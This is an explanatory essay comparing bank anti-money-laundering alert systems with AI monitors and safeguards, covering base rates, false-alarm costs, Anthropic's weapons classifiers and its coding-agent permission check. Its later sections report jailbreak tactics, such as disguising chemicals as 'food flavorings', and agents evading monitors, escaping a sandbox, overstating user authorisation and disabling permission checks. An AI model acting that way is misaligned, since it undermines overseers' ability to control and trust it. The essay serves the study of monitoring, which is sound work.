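Whether 8 per cent precision is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a case has probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it costs on average (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone costs *p* × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

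*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, almost every passenger whom airport guards search is innocent, but missing a bomb would do far more harm than an unnecessary search.

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 in staff time and inconvenience, and a missed case of ordinary laundering does $5,000 of harm. An alert is then worth reviewing if the chance that it is real exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1 per cent. Only one in 1,050 of the first detector's alerts is real, so they would not be worth a person's time, but alerts also flagged by an independent second check would be.

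If each harmful conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster, a miss costs $10 million on average. Alerts are then worth reading even if only about one in 200,000 is real. That precision is about 2,000 times lower than the minimum for laundering, purely because the possible loss is larger. All 100,000 alerts are now worth reading, since reading them costs $5 million and the 95 real cases among them represent $950 million of expected damage.

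The cost of a miss includes only the damage that a flag would have prevented, so the rule in Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) excludes any loss that occurs even after a correct flag. If nine in ten attackers would get the same help from an open-weight model, a miss costs $1 million instead of $10 million and the threshold rises to one in 20,000. The cost of a false alarm also varies with what the company does next. If a miss costs $10 million, a second automated check that costs a cent is worthwhile even at a probability of one in a billion. If wrongly reporting someone to the police does $20,000 of harm, the company should want a probability of at least one in 500 before reporting them, and a higher one if it thinks $20,000 understates the harm.

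Under this rule, a large enough imagined loss justifies flagging everything. If every missed conversation cost $10 billion, the threshold would be one in 200 million. A conversation picked at random would exceed it, so people would have to read all 100 million. Anyone who uses the rule this way relies on a damage estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Too few people to read the alerts

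The threshold rule also depends on having enough reviewers to read every case worth reading. Suppose the company has 20 reviewers who can read a total of 480 alerts a day. If they pick at random from the day's 100,000, they will find about one harmful conversation every two days. Now suppose the company makes its detector stricter, so that recall falls to 60 per cent and the false positive rate to 0.0004 per cent. The detector then produces 60 true alerts and 400 false ones a day, and the reviewers can read them all. Although the stricter detector misses far more harmful conversations, the reviewers find 60 a day, more than a hundred times as many as before.

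Sorting alerts by score avoids the worst of this problem, because reviewers can start with the most suspicious and leave the rest unread. How far they get depends on how many reviewers there are. Once the queue is full, an alert should be added only if it is more likely to be real than the one it displaces. If missing a real case would cost $10 million either way, that cost doesn't affect the choice between the two alerts. A large possible loss is a good reason to hire more reviewers, but until the company does, it doesn't justify adding weaker alerts to a full queue.

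Reviewer fatigue makes the problem worse, because someone reading 24 of the first detector's alerts a day would see a real one about every 44 working days and might well dismiss it out of habit. According to Axelsson, people in security have long known that an attacker should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are more used to false alarms.

### When nobody knows the base rate

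All these calculations assumed a base rate of one in a million, and Axelsson's two break-ins a day were also a guess. For AI systems, the base rate depends heavily on what counts as harmful. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe "monitor evasion", such as an agent disabling tests without permission, in 1.9 per cent of the sessions in its public dataset. An AI judge identified these cases, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent would account for about half of them. Transluce tried to prevent such errors by having a second model challenge the severe cases while Transluce refined the judge's instructions. However, almost half of the severe evasion cases also came from one user.

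At a base rate near 2 per cent, most of a good detector's alerts would be correct. Deliberate scheming appears to be far rarer. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, and no real session triggered its highest severity level, which SecurityBrief New Zealand says is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. There was still no confirmed case of rogue AI in mid-2026, so the base rate could be zero, in which case every alert would be false however good the detector.

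A run without alerts can put an upper limit on the base rate, but only if recall is known. Suppose a monitor with 95 per cent recall checks 30 million sessions and flags none. The true rate is then probably below one in 10 million. If recall is really 1 per cent, the true rate could be as high as one in 100,000, and if the monitor cannot detect this kind of harm, the result sets no limit at all. Measuring recall requires harmful cases, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests about 100 labelled examples for a useful estimate. To get that many from its own traffic, the illustrative company would have to find every harmful conversation, including the ones its detector missed.

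The company could search for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. With five misses among nearly 100 million, reviewers would have to read about 20 million to find one. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate the rate of missed cases to within 20 per cent, which here would take a sample of well over a billion conversations. They show that sampling more heavily where a second classifier is unsure can halve the work, but even half that sample is more conversations than the company has.

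A smaller sample would probably make the detector look better than it is. Even if the detector missed half of all harmful conversations, reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly find no harmful ones, and they would then estimate recall at 100 per cent. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same bias in document searches. In one scenario, the estimates averaged 31 per cent when true recall was 25 per cent. The bias grows as the cases become rarer.

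False positives are much easier to measure than missed harm. When harm is extremely rare, nearly every alert is false, so the company can estimate the false positive rate by dividing alerts by conversations. The company is then tempted to tune the monitor until it raises few alerts, because it sees the drop in false alarms immediately but not the loss of recall.

Developers can instead test a monitor on harmful behaviour that they stage themselves, but this measures recall only on the attacks they thought of. In a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. Staged tests also can't supply the base rate, which the threshold rule needs. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a detector's probabilities to a new base rate. If a detector gives a case a 99.9 per cent chance of being harmful on a test set that is half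 harmful, the adjusted chance is 9 per cent when the real base rate is one in 10,000, and one in a million when it is one in a billion.

The base rate can also jump when a company changes its model, because every copy of the new model has the same tendencies. In mid-2026 OpenAI paused an internal model after seeing behaviour its tests had not captured, according to an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. The model had spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, found one, and posted its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on the same step, so the escape rate estimated from even perfect records of their behaviour would have been zero.

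## Did machine learning solve the false-alarm problem in banks?

Machine learning has reduced the false-alarm problem in banks but not solved it. Since HSBC replaced fixed rules with a machine-learning model, it has had far fewer alerts and filed more suspicious activity reports (SARs). Most of its alerts probably still lead to nothing, and its published figures don't show whether the extra reports concern real criminals.

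### From a rule to a score

A typical rule might flag any customer who makes three cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 within ten days. It would catch Dennis Pruitt, the invented tile-shop owner, but would miss him if he switched to deposits of $6,900. It would also flag an honest restaurant that deposits $8,000 in cash after every busy night. If the bank made an exception for restaurants, a launderer could buy one to avoid the rule. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) call the job of keeping such rules up to date "Sisyphean" in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*.

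A machine-learning model scores each case using many facts at once. Jullum and colleagues built one with data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They described each transaction with up to 1,767 variables, including the sender's age group, the receiver's industry, both parties' payments over the previous two months and the results of any earlier alerts about them. They labelled each past transaction 1 if the bank had reported it to the authorities and 0 if it hadn't. The software then built a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. Together, the trees estimate how likely it is that the bank should report a new transaction.

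Pruitt's deposits might score 0.6, because his account is new and he told the bank to expect about $4,000 a week. The same deposits from a restaurant with ten years of similar takings might score 0.02.

The bank then investigates the cases with the highest scores. With the Google software that HSBC uses, a bank can set the score threshold by stating how many investigations it expects to do each month. In the sample output in Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model*, increasing investigations from 5,000 to 8,000 a month raises the number of known cases found from 48 to 51, out of 60.

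### What HSBC measured

HSBC first kept its rules and used a model to decide which of their alerts a person should see, according to Nish Ranatunga, its head of financial crime risk models, quoted by O'Donogue in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes the same arrangement. This arrangement saves work, but it can't find launderers the rules missed. HSBC later worked with Google to have the model detect suspected laundering directly, and began using it for British customers in the second half of 2021.

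Google Cloud (2023) announced that alerts at HSBC had fallen by more than 60 per cent and that the bank was finding two to four times more "true positive risk". May (2023), an HSBC executive, wrote in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* that the bank was finding twice as much financial crime in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* describes the drop in alerts as 60 per cent fewer false positives.

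The two wordings describe almost the same thing when nearly all alerts are false. Google Cloud quotes an industry figure that about 98 per cent of alerts never lead to a SAR. If HSBC's old system was typical, 1,000 alerts would have produced 20 SARs and 980 false alarms. With 60 per cent fewer alerts and two to four times as many SARs, the new system would produce 400 alerts, of which 40 to 80 would lead to a SAR. False alarms would fall by 63 to 67 per cent. The share of alerts leading to a SAR would rise from 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, a large improvement, but at least four in five alerts would still not lead to a SAR.

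HSBC measured the results itself by comparing the 12 months after the switch with the 12 months before. It adjusted for the time of year and left out the first month because a backlog of detections could have distorted the comparison. According to a footnote in Google Cloud's announcement, "true positive risk" means the number of SARs filed. Ranatunga was still using that measure in 2025, when he said that HSBC had found more than twice as many SARs as under its rules.

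Better detection is only one possible reason for the rise in SARs. The new system also shows analysts why a customer scored highly, which may make them more willing to report. For British personal customers, the year before the switch was during the pandemic, when spending was unusual, and a seasonal adjustment wouldn't correct for that. These effects would have to be very large to explain a fourfold rise, so the model probably found more activity that analysts considered suspicious.

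HSBC also tests the model against the existing system in each country before adopting it, according to *HSBC* (Katkov, 2023). Katkov wrote this profile for Celent, a research firm that had given the bank an award. Neither HSBC nor Google sponsored the profile, but it relies on the bank's own account of the results and gives no figures for the improvement in SARs per alert.

An outside test would run both systems on the same customers over the same months. Analysts would review the alerts without knowing which system had raised them, and the testers would publish counts as well as ratios. The testers would look closely at customers whom only the old rules flagged, because HSBC could have doubled its suspicious activity reports and still missed some cases that the rules used to catch. Comparing yearly totals can't reveal that. The testers would also need a random sample of customers whom neither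 system flagged, and some feedback from the police on which reports were useful.

### Fewer alerts, or fewer launderers caught?

A bank can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but it will then miss more launderers. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives an extreme example. It uses synthetic data, so the researchers knew which of the 1.43 million test transactions were laundering. They compared a learned model with a simple rule that flagged very large payments and certain cross-border ones.

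| | Simple rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 150,000 | 72 |
| Laundering transactions caught | 525 | 64 |
| Laundering transactions missed | 1,172 | 1,633 |
| Precision | 0.35% | 89% |
| Recall | 31% | 3.8% |

The model's alerts were nearly all correct, but it missed 96 per cent of the laundering. The rule caught eight times as much, but false alarms far outnumbered its correct alerts. The comparison is unfair because a lower threshold would have let the model raise more alerts and miss fewer cases. Still, a bank that advertised only the model's precision would seem to have solved the problem.

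Jullum and colleagues compared their machine-learning model with the existing system at the bank DNB, holding recall (the share of reported transactions found) fixed. They trained the model on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the following six months. The bank's rules had flagged 2,557 of these, and the bank had reported 147. To find 95 per cent of the reported transactions, staff using the model would have had to check 36 per cent fewer transactions than under the existing system. To find 80 per cent, they would have had to check 51 per cent fewer.

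This is better evidence than HSBC's, because the researchers tested both methods on the same transactions and published their design. Two of the five authors worked for DNB, so the study isn't fully independent. It also can't show that the model finds new launderers. Every reported case in the data had first triggered one of the bank's rules, so at best the model could find the same cases with less work.

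The saving might also be smaller in practice. Only about half the test transactions were ordinary ones that had never triggered an alert, whereas a real bank handles millions of those a day. Jullum and colleagues expected slightly better results in live use, because ordinary transactions are easier to tell apart from reported ones. That may be true of the percentages, but if a model wrongly flagged even one in 1,000 ordinary transactions, a bank with five million a day would get 5,000 extra false alarms daily. DNB could avoid these extra alarms by using the model only to rank the alerts from its rules, but that is a harder task. The model scored a reported transaction above a randomly chosen unreported one 91 per cent of the time across the whole test set, but only 82 per cent among alerts.

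The study's most useful finding for AI developers is that training on dismissed alerts improves detection. When the researchers left these alerts out, the share of transactions that staff would need to check to reach 95 per cent recall rose from 31.5 to 37.3 per cent. Jullum and colleagues suspect that some banks don't store their dismissed alerts. A company that monitors AI agents should store its own, including the reviewer's reasons, because they are the examples that most resemble real misbehaviour.

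Newer work with real data supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) compared 148 claims that a Norwegian insurer had refused and reported as suspected laundering with about 2.5 million that it had never investigated. Their best model put nearly two thirds of the reported cases among the 2 to 6 per cent of claims it ranked most suspicious. A random ordering would have put about 4 per cent of them there. The model also beat the insurer's existing rules, though the insurer won't disclose by how much.

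At full scale, reviewing 4 per cent of 2.5 million claims would still mean checking 100,000. Those might contain roughly 96 of the 148 cases, or about one for every 1,000 claims reviewed. The reviews would be easier to justify because they would also find ordinary insurance fraud, and reviewers could stop the payment, whereas a bank that files a SAR often lets the transaction go through.

Goldar and colleagues got their best result by training the model on suspected fraud as well as suspected laundering. When trained only on suspected laundering, it caught 53 per cent of those cases instead of 65 per cent, because it had too few examples to learn from. An AI developer could similarly train a monitor for deliberate sabotage partly on the more common cases in which agents cheat on their tasks, but this would help only if sabotage looks something like cheating.

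### Models learn whom analysts reported

Except for the one tested on synthetic data, all these models learned from past decisions to report customers, who may be innocent. Goldar and colleagues searched public court records and found that none of the cases the insurer reported had led to a prosecution for money laundering.

Two of those cases show how wide a range of cases the model was trained to treat as laundering. In one, a damaged sports car worth about $80,000 had an altered chassis number, and its electronics matched a car reported stolen abroad. In the other, a customer claimed about $90,000 for a burglary that appeared to be faked. The customer's income was too low to explain the goods, so the insurer suspected undeclared earnings or some other crime. The investigator could have asked for bank statements but decided they weren't necessary.

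Jullum and colleagues defend using past reports as the label. A Norwegian bank's legal task is to decide whether a transaction is suspicious, and the outcome of any trial is "in principle not relevant" to it. DNB tells customers that its threshold for reporting is low. Past reports are a reasonable guide to what the law requires a bank to report, but a poorer guide to crime. Goldar and colleagues cite research by Ogbeide and others in which the judgements of experienced anti-money-laundering professionals matched court outcomes no better than those of novices.

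A model trained on analysts' past decisions can reproduce their blind spots. Suppose a bank's analysts have always reported shopkeepers with too much cash but rarely questioned companies that pay each other for vague consulting work. The model gives those companies low risk scores, so nobody investigates or reports them. The next version of the model is then trained on another year of records in which they appear harmless.

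If an investigation ends without a suspicious activity report or the customer's removal, Google Cloud's AML AI treats it as having found too little risk to justify either, according to *Lifecycle of a risk case*. The product measures recall against the cases a bank has already recorded, so launderers whom nobody noticed don't count as misses. Google Cloud's *AML AI overview* warns that accuracy depends partly on the volume and quality of those records.

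Incomplete labels can also make a good detector look bad. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulates payments in which only 14.5 per cent of the criminal ones ever receive a confirmed label. A detector that flagged every criminal payment and nothing else would have a measured precision of just 14.5 per cent, because the rest of its alerts would count as false. Evasive schemes in the simulation are labelled about half as often as standard ones, so a model that was unusually good at finding them would be underrated. The numbers are specific to the simulation, but any bank that treats unreported customers as innocent has the same problem.

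However, a learned model can do more than copy old decisions. According to Katkov, HSBC's found new patterns, such as the misuse of business loans, that nobody had designed a model to look for. Analysts could recognise the problem once the software had pointed it out. The blind spot is harder to fix when analysts would see nothing wrong even after looking at the case.

One remedy is to investigate some customers whom the model rates as low-risk. Google's product lets a bank raise an "exploratory" alert for reasons other than risk, such as improving its training data. Most of these investigations would find nothing, and they would help only if the analysts could recognise money laundering when they saw it.

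### Is AI misuse more like card fraud or laundering?

Card fraud is easier to learn from than money laundering. Someone who finds a stranger's purchase on her statement usually complains within weeks, and the bank can then correct the payment's label. Some complaints are mistaken or dishonest, and some victims never check their statements. But complaints come from outside the bank's monitoring, so they can reveal fraud that both the software and the analysts missed. Jullum and colleagues note that banks rarely learn whether a suspected launderer was guilty, unlike with other kinds of financial fraud.

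AI misuse often has a victim, but the complaint seldom reaches the AI company. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice calls her bank or the police. She doesn't know which company's model produced the voice, and the company never finds out that the request it allowed was part of a fraud. If the police or banks passed confirmed cases back to AI companies, this kind of misuse would become more like card fraud. The most serious misuse is more like laundering, because when someone spends months collecting advice on making a weapon, there may be no victim to report it until the weapon is used.

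Misalignment, too, is sometimes obvious to the user and sometimes not. When a coding agent deletes a company's live database, the user complains within minutes, and the developer gets a clear label. When an agent does slightly worse work than it could on a safety test, the user may be satisfied and have no complaint, as with laundering. This kind of misalignment may be even harder to label than laundering, because an agent that can write a convincing explanation for its user can give the same explanation to the reviewer who decides the label.

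AI developers have one advantage over banks, whichever kind of monitoring the banks use. They can put a copy of the model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and see what it does, whereas a bank can't rerun March with a different cash threshold to see what Pruitt would have done.

### When AI writes the reports

Banks are beginning to automate the work that follows an alert. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of AI agents that plan an investigation, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and draft the suspicious activity report (SAR), while another agent checks the quality of the draft. The system is intended to free staff for analysis.

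Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, expects machine learning to flood the authorities with suspicious activity reports (SARs) rather than solve the false-alarm problem. A small team that now works through a handful of cases a week could handle dozens, and Butler predicts a surge in SARs over two to four years. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo, told Butler that AI agents will "guarantee" more SARs, but "not necessarily better" ones. Filings were already at a record. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* counts more than 4.1 million in the calendar year, 8 per cent more than in 2024. That count leaves out follow-up and corrected reports, which Butler estimates would add about 20 per cent.

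Butler's article is a forecast and contains no data on the quality of AI-drafted reports. But a few early adopters could cause the surge, because the largest American institutions each file more than 500 SARs a day while the average community bank files fewer than one a week. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity* reported that officials from the regulator, Austrac, had met several banks to urge them to use AI more carefully and had reportedly reprimanded a major one in private. Austrac's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency didn't want large numbers of low-quality reports.

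Cheaper drafting could give banks a reason to send many weaker reports, because it lowers the chance of crime at which reporting is worthwhile. Suppose a report costs a bank $100 in staff time, and failing to report a case that later proves criminal costs it $10,000 in expected penalties. Reporting is then worthwhile for the bank when the chance of crime exceeds about 1 per cent. If AI cuts the cost of a report to $10, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. A detective would still need as long as before to read each report.

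Good software could instead help analysts dismiss weak cases and explain strong ones more clearly. Someone would have to track how often investigators use the reports to find out which is happening, because the number of SARs would rise either way. A bank whose drafting software merely doubled its filings would appear to be finding twice as much crime by the measure HSBC used for its detection system. If the bank then trained its next model on those filings, the model would learn to flag more customers like those in the weakest reports.

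## How accurate are the AI monitors now in use?

The AI monitors with published error rates rarely stop harmless activity, but how much harm they miss is far less certain. A screen for weapons requests run by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, stops about one exchange in 2,000. Anthropic's automatic check on coding agents wrongly blocks about one harmless action in 250, and in tests it has missed anywhere from 6 to 81 per cent of harmful actions, depending mainly on how the testers chose those actions. Most of these figures come from developers testing their own products.

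### From a cheap check to a human reviewer

When a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body, a probe can score the chatbot's internal activity for signs of harmful content as it writes its answer. The probe only adds up numbers the chatbot has already computed, so it takes very little extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

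The student's question scores high, so the system passes the exchange to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise weapons requests. The classifier reads the question and answer together, and the system combines its score with the probe's. If the combined score is low, the student gets her answer and never learns about the check. If it is high, the company cuts off the answer or gives the request to a weaker model.

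The company can set a low threshold for the probe to flag a conversation, because a flag leads only to a closer look. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more computation then examines those that are.

A provider learns little about a user from one stopped exchange, so it also needs to look at the account. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says that Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests. An employee can then read an account's history, as the bank's analyst did with Dennis Pruitt's deposits, and decide whether to close the account.

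### Anthropic's screen for weapons requests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version of Anthropic's screen. The developers wrote rules for which kinds of content to allow and which to block, used them to generate training examples, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs, which made it hard to use widely.

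Attackers also exploited the separate checking of requests and answers. For example, they got the chatbot to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the request. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. It then reduced the computation needed by running that classifier only on exchanges flagged by a lighter check, and later by using a probe as the lighter check.

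| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

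The clearest improvement is in computing costs. The newest design would add less than 1 per cent to them, assuming the original design still added 23 per cent. The new design explains less of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent than it seems to, because Anthropic's later version of the original design, with a new threshold, already refused only 0.073 per cent.

There is less evidence on how often the monitors miss attacks. Anthropic paid people to try to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five. Testers found one serious weakness in the newest design in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate they would have found about four, but if the attempts were independent, a system no better than the original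 would do this well by chance about one time in nine. Experts outside the paid programme broke the two-classifier version on every question, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 old attack exchanges, and roughly 1.4 per cent succeeded against the best probe. That is a good result, but those attackers had been trying to beat a different system. An attacker who can see which requests fail will keep changing them until one works.

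### What a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means

Anthropic ran the newest design silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. That share is the denominator in the precision formula. Of 100 million exchanges, the probe would send 5.5 million to the classifier and the system would stop 50,000.

If one exchange in a million is harmful, there are only 100 cases to find, and precision would be 0.2 per cent even if the system found them all. If harmful exchanges were a hundred times more common and recall were 95 per cent, precision would be 19 per cent. At that recall, no more than about one exchange in 1,900 could be a harmful weapons request, because otherwise the system would have refused more exchanges than it did.

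A precision of 0.2 per cent may be acceptable for withholding one answer, since the user can ask a different question, but it is far too low to justify closing an account. Repeated flags are much better evidence. Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, while someone who sends 1,000 ordinary messages a month would expect one false flag every two months. Thirty flags in an afternoon would stand out. But the ordinary work of someone like a toxicologist looks suspicious every day, so an employee still has to read the conversations before closing an account.

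### The check on coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how another Claude model can give permission instead. Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. The model screens most other actions with a quick yes-or-no answer, then reasons step by step about any it flags.

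Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the slower reasoning cut that to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the reasoning also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Like a bank's record of reported customers, the 52 cases also leave out any that nobody noticed.

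Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two more tests, one designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harsher test, designed so that things the agent was allowed to change were next to similar things it was not allowed to change.

| Harmful actions tested | Number | Missed |
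|---|---|---|
| Staged attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's staged attacks, after Anthropic improved the check | not published | 7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of agents going too far | 52 | 17% |
| Agents going too far on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

The check works well when an action is dangerous in itself but poorly when the danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic found the same pattern in the real cases. In most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the risk but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A bank analyst makes a similar mistake when she notices an odd deposit but accepts a weak explanation for it.

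The 81 per cent miss rate is partly due to the exemptions, which kept many of the harmful actions from reaching the model. Among the actions that did reach it, the check still missed 70 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Real work is rarely as ambiguous as the test, so neither figure predicts how the check would perform in ordinary use.

People caught far fewer of the plainly dangerous commands than the software did. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and secretly replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, the kind of fatigue that Axelsson feared among security staff. Real users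 may be more careful, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, but real users approve 97 per cent of prompts.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages would also not reflect how often harm occurred overall if the safety systems flagged a larger share of one group's sessions.

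The number of blocks alone doesn't show how well the check works. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the check is "doing real work". But if a session has 26 actions and the check wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of them, about 10 per cent of sessions would include a block even if no agent did anything wrong. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent learns why its action was blocked and usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

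### Safeguards for hacking and biology

Figures for the newest models are harder to interpret because developers mostly publish how much rates have changed instead of the rates themselves. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms: Claude Fable, which is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is mainly for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for version 5.1 of both, reports that Fable's classifiers flagged every example in a test set of harmful hacking requests.

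A perfect score may mean that the classifiers are excellent or that the test is too easy to reveal their mistakes. A related test was hard enough that an older model's safeguards missed some requests to find security flaws in compiled programs. According to the card, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less harmless defensive work than Fable 5 did, though more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

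Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. An earlier change had cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

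If the second biology cut applied to the blocks left after the first, nine of every 100 original blocks remain. Either at least 91 of the 100 were unnecessary, or Anthropic now lets through some requests it should block. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks is not enough to confirm this.

A blocked request usually goes to an older fallback model instead of being refused. For cybersecurity requests, that model is Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 is about as good at hacking tasks as Opus 4.8. An attacker loses the extra help a stronger model would give but still gets the help Opus 4.8 gives. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. The cybersecurity safeguards also make Fable 5.1 less useful to honest users. paddo notes that they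 lowered its score on a coding benchmark by about five points, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

### Real misuse and mostly staged misalignment

Anthropic's monitoring has caught some serious misuse by real attackers, though not always in time to prevent harm. In November 2025 the company disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers got the model to help by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts.

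Threat reports leave out the attackers nobody noticed, so miss rates come from paid testers and prepared test sets. These are reasonable substitutes, since a tester trying to get weapons advice does much the same thing a criminal would.

Staged cases are less convincing as evidence that a monitor can catch misalignment. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to finish the job, it misjudges the consequences, hidden instructions in a file or web page hijack it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its check on real examples of eagerness and honest mistakes, but it had none of an agent pursuing its own goal, which it says it does not currently see in practice.

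Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside Anthropic found the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says these problems affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses by the model) and were all attempts to finish the user's task. This rate is not directly comparable with Transluce's finding of severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 per cent of sessions, because a session can contain many completions. If each session contained 200 completions and the problems were spread evenly, 0.01 per cent of completions would be about 2 per cent of sessions.

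The 0.01 per cent also includes only what the monitor found. To learn what it might miss, Anthropic runs tests in which a model tries to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Mythos 5.1 finished the task undetected in up to 22 per cent of attempts. The monitor could have missed a larger share of the attempts that succeeded, because some of the others may have failed on their own.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can do even worse. When testers told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to evade such a monitor, the monitor's recall fell below 11 per cent, according to Forkast, a trade news site. In both tests the model had been told to hide something, so the results show what it can do but not how often it would try unprompted. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

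### What an AI provider can do that a bank cannot

Pruitt's bank sees three cash deposits but not the drug dealer handing him the money, and it can compare the deposits only with Pruitt's own estimate of his takings. An AI company can often see the whole request and everything the agent does in response. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The automatic check blocked the action because it could compare the role with the request.

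Reading the text helps less when the user lies about why he wants something. The hackers who posed as security testers wrote requests that a real tester might write. To tell the two apart, a company needs facts from outside the conversation, which is why Anthropic vets the organisations that want to use Mythos.

AI companies can also test their safeguards on past incidents. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI tested its production safeguards on a replay of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. A test on one known incident is weak evidence of how well safeguards will handle the next one, particularly if the developer already knows what to look for.

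The tests with Apollo were more informative. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic improved the check, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Banks cannot measure new software this way, because launderers will not repeat their past schemes for a test.

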